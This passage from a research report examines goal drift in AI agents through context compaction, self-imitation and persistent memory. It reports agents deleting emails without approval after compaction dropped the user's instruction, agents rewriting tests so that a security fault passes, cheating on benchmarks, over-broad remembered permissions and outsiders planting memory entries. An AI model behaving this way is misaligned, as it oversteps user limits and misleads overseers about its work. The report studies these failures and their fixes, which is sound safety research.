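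Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the history alone causes drift and found that it caused little. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and kept the pressure that followed. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower than with the real history. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for failing to sell.

Meaningful but irrelevant text may have a larger effect. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B kept a ledger in 400-step runs, adding one to a counter at each step, and made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted irrelevant prose and fake codes before every step, the counter went wrong in 20 of 20 runs, but there was no detectable effect on the rest of each step's arithmetic and copying. A counter isn't a goal, and Serval doesn't treat it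 as one, but an agent must also carry a standing instruction forward while other text piles up. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which prohibitions weakened as conversations grew longer, while rules about what to do persisted.

### How an agent comes to imitate itself

Training teaches a language model to continue text consistently with what came before. This lets users teach it a task by example, but the agent's own past actions also work as examples. Suppose the purchasing agent skips a price comparison because an order is urgent. When the model reads that order in its history, it becomes slightly more likely to skip the comparison on the next one. If it does, the history contains two examples, and the original reason may have disappeared by then.

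To separate the effect of imitation from that of distance, Arike and colleagues kept the messages sent to the agent during the temporary phase but replaced all its replies with the same meaningless sentence. An agent that only imitated its earlier replies would have kept producing nonsense and never traded. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be affected most. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, so the team called the evidence suggestive.

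The two models also continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when continuing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong shares in some runs when continuing GPT-4o mini's record, which it had never done when continuing its own. Again, most of the differences were not significant, and a large gap between the models remained.

Serval's evidence for self-imitation is cleaner but comes from a simpler task. Partway through the ledger, Serval altered one of the model's past answers so that the counter was ten too high. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When a line stating the true count preceded every later message, the model recovered in all 20 runs, usually within one step.

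Imitation can also keep an agent on course, which may explain why a firmly worded goal nearly eliminated drift in the pressure test but not after a temporary goal. Under pressure alone, the agent only had to repeat its early, correct choices, but after a temporary goal it had to stop following dozens of its own examples. A company should therefore test the purchasing agent both on runs that start with an empty history and on runs that start with a few shortcuts already in it.

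### How compaction drops instructions

After compaction, the agent's context contains only the standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue, so the agent can no longer see anything from earlier in the run that the summary left out. The work would stall if the summary omitted the open orders or the sellers' offers, but it could continue without the manager's remark that the agent must ask before ordering.

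In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described losing control of an agent in this way. Yue had told OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can manage email, to suggest messages to delete but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

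Yue attributed the failure to compaction but was not sure that this fully explained it. Yue had tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but thought one might have remained. Accounts also differ on how much the agent deleted, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" emails.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could lead an agent to delete emails without approval. The agent, running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, reviewed an inbox under the instruction not to act until told to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent then received a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails without approval after compaction in 30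 of them.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Two of those 25 ended in unauthorised deletions, compared with 28 of the 75 where it was missing. When the user's next message restated the instruction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. So the missing instruction caused much of the harm, but some agents deleted emails even when they had the instruction.

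Chen's study covered more models and more kinds of rule. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, worked for a while, and then got a request that would break the rule. Five rules were arbitrary company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 spending limit. Four were safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Chen ran each task three times for each of seven models under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The conditions were no rule, the rule in view, ordinary compaction, two kinds of deliberate tampering, and two in which the software protected the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, so no one had to judge the result.

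| Model | No rule given | Rule in view | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The percentages are the share of episodes that broke the rule. DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule at all, and Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending task look normal. But each cell contains only 27 episodes, so the difference is 16 episodes versus 10, which could easily be chance.

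The failure came mostly from the summary. When different models wrote the summary and acted on it, violations depended mainly on which one wrote it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's. For five of the models, an independent judge checked whether each compacted history still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% when it did and 38% when it did not, close to the 37% in the inbox experiment.

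The source of the rule also mattered. Violations of company policies didn't increase after compaction when the policy was in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses preserve. They rose by 50 percentage points when a user had given the rule during the run, 45 when it came from memory and 33 when a tool had returned it. The purchasing agent's rule about safe parts is therefore fairly secure, because it is part of the sealed configuration, but a manager's emailed request on the second day of a negotiation to avoid one firm for now is less secure.

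### Repeated summaries

An agent may compact its history many times in a long run, and each new summary draws on the last. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation, each mentioned only once. The decisions included a retry limit of seven instead of the usual three and a client's veto on a popular database. With the full conversation in view, the model kept all 20. It kept 91% after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three. It continued working with full confidence, replacing the lost decisions with ordinary defaults.

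A fall to 46% in three rounds means keeping about 77% per round. At that rate, ten rounds would leave about 7%, or one or two of the 20 decisions. Later losses might be slower, since the decisions that survive early rounds may be the more memorable ones. The test was also severe, because the third summary had shrunk the material 31-fold. Zahn and Chana were also arguing for a separate database they had designed. But ten compactions is not extreme. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that OpenAI's models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average when the software triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens.

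Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on long programming tasks. In one, the agent had to rebuild a program it could run but not read. Three rules banned copying the original, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of these rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, even though the software had explicitly told the models to preserve constraints. Changing how often the history was compacted into summaries barely affected the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a company that tracks only finished work wouldn't notice the loss.

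In 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, the summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of their instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can usually recover a lost requirement from its files, which already contain the half-finished product, but nothing in the files records that a user asked it not to touch something.

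A lost rule doesn't always explain a violation, though. In the program-rebuilding task, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that the violation may instead cause the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in its summary.

Whether a dropped rule counts as goal drift depends on how one defines the goal. The agent in Chen's tests hasn't acquired a new aim, and it acts much like a fresh copy that never received the rule. But its actions now systematically bring about something its designers ruled out, which fits the definition of drift used here. A dropped rule is also much easier to fix than a change in dispositions. When Chen's software copied the rule back into the context after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero for all seven models.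 Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out users' standing instructions as they arrived and store them separately, which preserved over 90% of them, compared with 17% for ordinary summaries.

### Evidence that drift levels off

Some evidence suggests that drift within a conversation stops growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared three open-weight models with GPT-4.1, which they used as a stand-in for goal-consistent behaviour. At each turn $t$, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

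$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

$q_t$ comes from the tested model and $p_t$ from GPT-4.1, and the divergence is zero when they are identical. In one task, the models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points while a user pushed for a chattier style. In another, they played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging a keyboard.

Dongre and colleagues found that divergence fluctuated within a band instead of rising steadily, and described it with a recurrence:

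$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

The function $g_t$ is the systematic push from imperfect memory, $\eta_t$ is random noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. To estimate where the process settles, they fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \eta_t$$

With no noise, the change is zero at $D^* = -a/b$. For LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders, the fit gave $a = 29.202$ and $b = -1.432$, so $D^* = 29.202/1.432 \approx 20.4$. A conversation that starts at a divergence of 10 has a predicted change of $29.202 - 14.32 = 14.9$, which takes it to 24.9. The next change is about $-6.4$, giving 18.5, and the values after that are 21.2 and 20.0. Each step multiplies the difference from 20.4 by $1+b = -0.432$, so the divergence overshoots 20.4 and quickly settles near it.

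Reminding agents of the goal lowered average divergence in the customer task by 6% to 12%. In the fitted model, LLaMA-3.1-8B's level fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but the 70B version's level rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, even though its average divergence in the customer task fell.

These fits are weaker evidence of a stabilising force than they look. The same regression would give a slope of $-1$ and explain half of the variance if the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average. The slopes for GPT-4.1 and the 70B model without reminders were $-0.957$ and $-1.049$, and both fits explained 49% of the variance. The data are consistent with a model that stayed equally far from GPT-4.1 throughout, with nothing pulling it back. The 8B model's fit with reminders has a slope of $-2.444$, which multiplies the distance from the supposed resting point of 17.6 by $-1.444$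 at each turn. Taken literally, this means the divergence would swing further from that point every turn.

The results are evidence against steady growth in divergence, at least over the roughly eight turns of these conversations. But GPT-4.1 read the same growing history as the tested model, so divergence would stay flat if a conversation pulled both away from the goal in the same direction. Arike and colleagues compared each agent with its own behavior in a run without pressure and found more drift after longer temporary phases.

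Reminders can also cause errors. When Serval repeated the ledger's full rules before every step, the model began to mislabel records as duplicates or miss real duplicates within 25 steps in every run. A short line with the exact count helped. A manager who wants the purchasing agent to keep to its goal would probably do better to repeat only the relevant rule than the whole handbook.

A reminder also requires a person or program to identify what the agent has lost. In Zahn and Chana's conversation, nothing restored the limit of seven retries once the summary had dropped it. Resetting the agent would have restored the limit only if someone had first added it to the sealed configuration, because a user had stated it only once, in the history that the reset discards.

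## How goals shift when memory is kept between runs

An agent that saves a user's instruction to a notes file can read it again in later runs. The file can also carry forward mistakes, guesses and habits, which can change what the agent pursues even though its weights stay fixed.

### Beliefs that change what a goal covers

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), AI alignment researcher Seth Herd explained how memory could shift an agent's goals. An agent uses its beliefs about the world to pursue its goal. Most new beliefs, such as where to file a report, only help it pursue the goal better, but a few change what the goal covers. Herd imagines an agent whose core values are to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. If it concludes that some animals or AI systems are people, and stores that conclusion, it will apply the same values very differently. Humans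 change this way too, as when a child learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

Herd would like developers to prevent such learning, but doubts that they can neatly separate it from the learning that makes memory useful. Suppose the purchasing agent writes these notes in its first month:

- The northern warehouse closes at four on Fridays.
- When a certificate has expired, the lab is usually just slow to renew it.
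- The manager would rather pay more than wait.

The warehouse note only helps the agent place orders on time. The certificate note may be true, but it changes which parts the agent treats as safe. The note about waiting changes what the agent considers a fair price, and that may be what the manager wants. A filter that blocked every note that affects what the agent considers safe or fair would block some of the most useful things it has learned.

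A reviewer can't tell from the certificate note whether it will cause goal drift. The agent might phone the lab to ask about the renewal, or it might stop checking dates altogether.

When Herd wrote, the evidence was mostly anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware or made radical statements in long conversations. Herd, who had not looked into the anecdotes closely, called for experiments, which other researchers have since run.

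### How to show that memory is the cause

An agent's memory may not be the reason it behaves worse over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 real emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering the twenty months to August 2001. Violations, such as leaking private information, accumulated as the company approached collapse, even for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

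To separate the two causes, the team built a memory from the first $\ell$ interactions, froze it, and put the same 40 test requests to the agent at each stage. A copy with no memory answered every request as well. The team blamed memory for a violation only if the copy with memory misbehaved, the copy without memory did not, and they could trace the offending content to a retrieved entry. The rate of such violations is

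$$q(\ell)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}U(x,\ell)$$

where $T$ is the set of test requests and $U(x,\ell)$ is 1 if memory caused a violation on request $x$, and 0 otherwise.

In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, $q$ reached 0.3 to 0.5 for memory designs that search widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that favours recent entries. Shuffling the interactions changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove the upward trend, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the team used requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates.

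Many of these violations don't look like changed goals. An assistant that tells one patient about another's treatment has used the wrong record but may still be trying to help. A further experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues is more relevant to goals. Agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform had saved a workflow note that exposed login details when followed. The researchers left this note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, violations became more common as the added text grew, and no agent flagged the problem.

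If an agent behaves differently with stored memories than with an empty memory, the stored text made a difference, but any extra text might distract a model. A stricter test also gives the agent harmless memories of the same length. If only the suspect memories change its behaviour, their content is the cause.

### Past cases that the agent copies

Within a run, an agent tends to imitate its own earlier actions, and a store of past cases lets it do so across runs. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, gives the example of a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the owner later asks it to bake cookies, the robot lets itself into the neighbour's flat for sugar because it does not understand that the owner had asked permission. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake by copying an old order for uncertified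 pads, if the manager had approved that order by phone and the record doesn't mention the call.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested seven leading models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. Without these memories, no model acted unsafely. With them, the models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average. One medical agent had learned that reassurance earned good feedback, and told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

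Because these memories were handwritten, the results show how agents act on such records, not how often the records arise. In a longer simulation, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, then suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it went on to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. The timing means little because the simulation followed one agent and used only ten test requests at each checkpoint, but it shows how an agent can turn a single success into a policy.

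Shao and colleagues also let a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, summarise its strategies after three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The team did not test equally long but irrelevant text, so the extra length may explain some of the drop in refusals. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%. In the 40 cases, the same advice cut unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

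Copying can also spread errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a faulty record misled the agent on a new task, and the agent then stored the faulty result, which could mislead it again. A simple model shows what this can do. Suppose the purchasing agent handles each order by copying one past order, picked at random from its file, and then adds the new order to the file. The file starts with nine careful orders and one careless one. Averaged over many agents, the careless share stays at 10%, but the agents drift apart, and in the long run the probability that an agent's careless share exceeds $s$ is

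$$P(\text{share} > s) = (1-s)^9$$

The agents all started with the same weights, instructions and file, but about 7.5% end up with more than a quarter of their orders careless, and about 17% with less than 2%.

This model assumes that the software is equally likely to pick careful and careless orders. If it instead retrieves careless orders more often because they are quicker and earn better ratings, the careless share eventually approaches 100%, though slowly when the advantage is small. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes a similar feedback loop, in which an agent's alignment erodes after release as its experience reinforces the change.

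### Taking over from an agent that drifted

A company might also upgrade the purchasing agent's model and keep the old model's records. *Inherited Goal Drift*, by Menon, Saebo and colleagues, shows what the new model may pick up. They reran the simulated investment fund from the earlier work by Arike and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one with extended reasoning and one without. They scored drift at each step from the agent's current holdings:

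$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

$B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in shares that serve the instructed goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in shares that serve the competing goal, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. An agent with 70% of its money in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3, and it can bring its score back to zero by correcting its holdings.

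The agent was instructed to pursue profit, while messages pressed it to cut emissions. Over 30 steps with ten random seeds, every model except GPT-4o mini showed no drift apart from small fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for ten more steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it.

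Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the instructed goal, and GPT-5-mini did so only when its instructions explicitly covered money it had already invested. All the models continued from the record of the same drifted run, so other records might have been easier or harder to recover from.

A model's own history can be just as hard to override. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did the reasoning version of Claude. In one run, the reasoning version noticed that its holdings were the opposite of what its instructions required and decided to sell them.

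The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the instructions were to put insured patients first. Most models returned to this goal after taking over a record in which the goal had drifted, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The competing goal was to treat the sickest patients first, so a model with a high drift score disobeyed its instructions but did not necessarily leave patients worse off.

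### A remark that becomes a rule

People often give instructions that apply only to the task at hand, and an agent may save them without that limit. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, use sets to describe how this goes wrong. $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ is the set of situations in which the original conversation $H$ justifies a behaviour, and $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ is the set that the saved memory $m$ covers. The agent has written too broad a note if

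$$\operatorname{sc}(m)\setminus\operatorname{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

that is, if the note covers situations that the conversation did not. An agent can also apply a carefully limited note too widely when it reads it later.

Suppose a manager tells an agent "no need to check with me" about an order for cleaning rags, and the agent saves a note about this for later runs. Of the next 100 orders, 95 are for cleaning supplies and five are for brake parts. If the note limits the permission to cleaning supplies and the agent follows it exactly, the agent still asks about all five orders for brake parts. If the note says only "don't ask for confirmation", the agent skips those five confirmations, which it needed.

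Liang and colleagues had an agent form memories from 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The researchers then gave the agent's note to a fresh session with a much riskier task and compared the result with a session that had no note. Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions in under 1% of episodes. With them, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The right action never depended on the memory, so the difference measures how often the agent applied it too broadly.

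A judge model compared 599 notes with the instructions behind them and rated 93% of the notes broader than what the user had said. Raw transcripts, which leave out nothing the user said, still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%. The judge's breadth ratings didn't consistently predict how unsafely the agent would act, so a company can't rely on reading the notes to judge how safe the agent is.

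The same study comes close to showing a change of goal. When users said "you should prioritize speed here", the models usually saved speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to the task at hand. These notes led agents to skip safety checks. The permission notes came only from coding chores, but they affected everyday tasks about as strongly as coding ones.

Even preferences unrelated to the job can have an effect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's private life, such as a habit of skimming novels, and then a professional task that required calling a tool. Memories that showed a trait, such as impatience, moved 38% to 83% of critical settings to a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories of the same length and format. The same problem appeared in three widely used memory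 systems, which often removed the personal context when they stored a preference.

In the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, the memories pushed the internal activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or cheap. When the researchers pushed the activations back, the model chose the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. This supports the idea that a stored preference affects the model much as an order does. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its rate of degraded settings only from 50% to 33%.

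Dabas and colleagues also scanned 6,062 real tools on 288 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents. The scanner flagged 608 of them, or 10%, as having settings that such memories could shift, for example whether a software project is private or public. The researchers then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the others. If those rates held across all 6,062 tools, roughly 840, or 14%, would be susceptible, though three successes are too few for a precise estimate.

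The team refined its scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible, and describes the results as a worst case. The scenarios show that ordinary preferences can cause harm, but not how often they do.

### Skills and shortcuts

Skills and shortcuts can cause more trouble than notes because an agent may run them without reconsidering. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes research that freezes an agent's weights and trains its skill documents instead. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent can reuse a skill learned from one success in a situation where the skill no longer fits.

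Liang and colleagues studied this with software tests, which check that a program behaves correctly. Over ten sessions, the agent correctly updated tests that were out of date and saved notes, such as a rule to update the test whenever it disagreed with the program. The researchers then switched to cases where the test was right and the program was broken. In one case, the program gave unknown users administrator rights. In 33 of 60 episodes, agents with notes changed the test so that it no longer caught this fault, compared with none of 15 episodes for agents without notes.

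On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, the notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only four points, and the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, went from 18% to 19%. Without any memory, the four models other than Fable 5 cheated in 28% to 30% of runs. Resetting Opus 4.8 would therefore remove the extra cheating its notes caused, but the agent would still cheat in about 29% of runs.

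An agent can also build a flawed tool and keep using it. When Shao and colleagues gave agents two similar tasks in a row, eight models acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. In some cases the tool they had made in the first task was insecure, and in others the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check when reusing it.

### Entries planted by outsiders

Agents save parts of the emails, web pages and documents they read, so an outsider can deliberately get text into an agent's memory. Ding and colleagues point out that such an entry can take effect long after the agent saved it, when checks on current inputs will no longer catch it. The purchasing agent might, for instance, save a false statement from a seller's email and act on it months later.

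*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) reports a test with 1,118 memory entries, 409 of them planted. An agent that kept its entire history available was the least secure on nearly every measure, and the planted entries stayed active and repeatedly influenced its later reasoning. Designs that set aside low-value memories reduced the harm. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a repair method that gradually weakens suspicious entries until they have almost no influence, while ordinary entries keep nearly full weight. Planted and ordinary entries overlapped considerably in their similarity to the request, so similarity alone would not have told them apart.

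Erasing the agent's memory removes a planted entry without anyone having to identify it. It also removes harmful notes that filters for malicious content will miss because the agent wrote them itself, based on innocent conversations.

### When memory helps

Memory might also make an agent's values more coherent. Herd describes "value crystallization," in which an agent reflects on its values, remembers its conclusions and gradually resolves conflicts among those values. The purchasing agent might notice that it holds cables to a looser safety standard than brakes, and settle on a single standard. An agent that restarts after every order could notice the conflict each time and never resolve it.

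But coherent values may not be the ones the designers wanted. The agent could make its standards consistent by applying the looser one to brakes. Herd thinks crystallization could help or harm alignment, possibly depending on the order of the agent's experiences. The argument is plausible, but Herd offers no experiments showing that crystallization happens.

There is better evidence that remembered corrections can help. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that stored successful attempts at harmful tasks became steadily less safe. Storing refusals stabilised safety but could make agents less useful on ordinary tasks. DeChant similarly proposes adding records of bad actions to an agent's memory so that it can recognise when it is starting to repeat them.

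A correction can overshoot, however. Liang and colleagues had users describe how uncritical feedback had hurt them, for example by letting errors through before an exam. With notes from these conversations, Opus 4.7 wrongly found flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The purchasing agent's note that "the foreman caught a forged certificate" might help it catch the next forgery, or lead it to reject good parts for months. The company would have to test the agent on both genuine and forged certificates to find out.

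## What restarting costs in performance

A reset deletes useful notes along with harmful ones. When the purchasing agent forgets its bad rule about the quick seller's certificates, it also forgets when the northern warehouse closes, how to fill in one seller's order form and which parts are still on their way. How much its performance drops depends on whether it can relearn these things and how long that takes.

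### What an agent has to rediscover

Memory can let an agent avoid solving the same problem twice. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) shows this with small agents that repeatedly attempted a game called Key-to-Door. Agents that remembered the layout succeeded at the door about 15% of the time on their first attempt and more than 80% on their ninth. An agent without that memory stayed near its first-attempt rate.

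Learning the details of a particular employer also saves work. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), an agent answered a stream of questions from a database whose layout and codes it had to work out. It ran 8.8 queries per question without memory and between 3.0 and 5.6 with it. Memory increased the number of correct answers and cut the cost of the run from $3.38 to between $1.68 and $2.01. The database's layout changed partway through, and a version of the agent that checked its notes against the live database finished with a reward of 0.565, compared with 0.500 for one that relied on records of its past work and 0.215 for the agent without memory.

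An agent can relearn a maze or a database by looking again, but some facts exist only in an earlier conversation. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested this with simulated customer service, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a user might agree on a partial refund in one episode but tell the agent not to pay it yet. In a later episode, the agent is asked to make the payment without being told the amount. A program confirmed that the agent could not find the amount anywhere else. Agents without memory never succeeded on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 also scored zero without memory in a smaller check, so using a stronger model did not help. With memory, agents succeeded on 55% to 100% of the easiest such tasks, depending on the memory design and the kind of work.

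On tasks that contained everything the agent needed, agents without memory succeeded 83% to 100% of the time.

The zero results from the design of the tests, which gave the agent no other way to learn the fact. In a real company, somebody could often include the agreed amount in the new request, so the restart would take some of that person's time instead of causing a failure.

### Turning saved state off

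An agent with memory often differs from one without it in other ways, such as its prompt or software. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences by running each test twice with the same model, prompt, tools, grader and random seed. Every episode in both runs started with an empty context. In one run, the agent could use whatever earlier episodes had saved, including memory records, skills, the user's profile, files and an index of past sessions. In the other, the software blocked access to all of it.

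The benchmark has 204 episodes in 26 groups. Within a group, an early episode might give the agent a rule that a later one requires but doesn't repeat. Scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows how much saved state added to the scores of seven models on one agent framework, Hermes.

| What the later task required | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact or preference | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
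| Using a correction in place of old information | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Repeating a workflow of several steps | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Looking up a stored reference at the right moment | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The overall score, averaged over the models, rose from about 0.52 to 0.70. Scores rose much less for workflows than for facts, probably because a capable model can work out a sensible procedure on its own. After every reset, the purchasing agent could work out again how to compare certificates, but not what the foreman preferred.

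These gains also depend on the software that saves and retrieves the state. When Xue and colleagues ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, in different frameworks, Hermes gained 0.13 and Agent-Zero lost 0.08. Agent-Zero did worst on remembered facts, where access to its own records lowered its score by 0.27. The benchmark consists of tasks that reward memory, so a company whose orders mostly stand alone should expect smaller gains.

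### Faster starts and similar finishes

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. The persistent agent kept its session, files, code and earlier results from one problem to the next. The restarted agent got a new session and an empty workspace for every problem.

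Besides the final score, the team measured how early each agent found good solutions, using the average over time of the best score so far:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \max_{j:\,t_j \le t} r_j \, dt$$

Here $B$ is the time allowed, $r_j$ is the score of attempt $j$ and $t_j$ is when the agent finished it. Suppose $B$ is 30 minutes and two agents both reach a final score of 80, one after 3 minutes and the other after 12. If neither had a working solution before that, the faster agent's $U$ is $80 \times 27/30 = 72$ and the slower one's is $80 \times 18/30 = 48$. If memory explains the difference in speed, it adds 24 points to $U$ without changing the final score.

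That example is close to what happened. All five agents found good solutions sooner with persistent state, but only one finished with a clearly better result.

| Agent | Gain in $U$ from persistence | Gain in final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The persistent agents led by an average of 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the lead came from reaching a first working solution sooner, by 9.2 minutes for Kimi K3 and 8.6 minutes for Sonnet 4.6. Once Qin and colleagues subtracted this head start and the quality of the first solution, the persistent agents did worse than the restarted ones at improving their solutions.

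The smaller gains may be noise. Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain in $U$ varied by up to 7.14 points across three runs, which is more than the average gain for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.4.

Within the Claude and GPT families, the stronger model benefited less from persistence in both its first and final solutions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already did well from an empty workspace, so they had less to gain from experience. As models improve, restarts may therefore hurt performance less on work that an agent can figure out alone. They will hurt just as much when the work depends on facts like the agreed refund, which no model can deduce.

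The team also tested whether the content of the agents' experience mattered. The agent started each task in a fresh session with either cards containing lessons from earlier tasks in the same series, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the related and unrelated cards improved the final score by similar amounts. If most of the improvement comes from general advice, developers could write that advice into the sealed configuration, test it once and keep restarting the agent. But this test covered only one series of forecasting problems.

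Whether a head start matters depends on the deadline. If brake pads are due on Thursday, a purchasing agent that starts on Monday has time to spend ten minutes learning how a seller's catalogue works, but it doesn't have that time when people are trapped in a stopped lift.

### Clearing the workspace in the middle of a job

Some jobs consist of many subtasks that depend on one another. When the company refits a lift, the motor it orders on Monday determines which brackets it needs on Wednesday, and a delay to either means rebooking the fitters. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers similarly linked work in data analysis. Its 68 tasks average 33 requests each, and a request typically depends on work done about 11 requests earlier. The agent writes code in a notebook that keeps its variables and intermediate results throughout the task.

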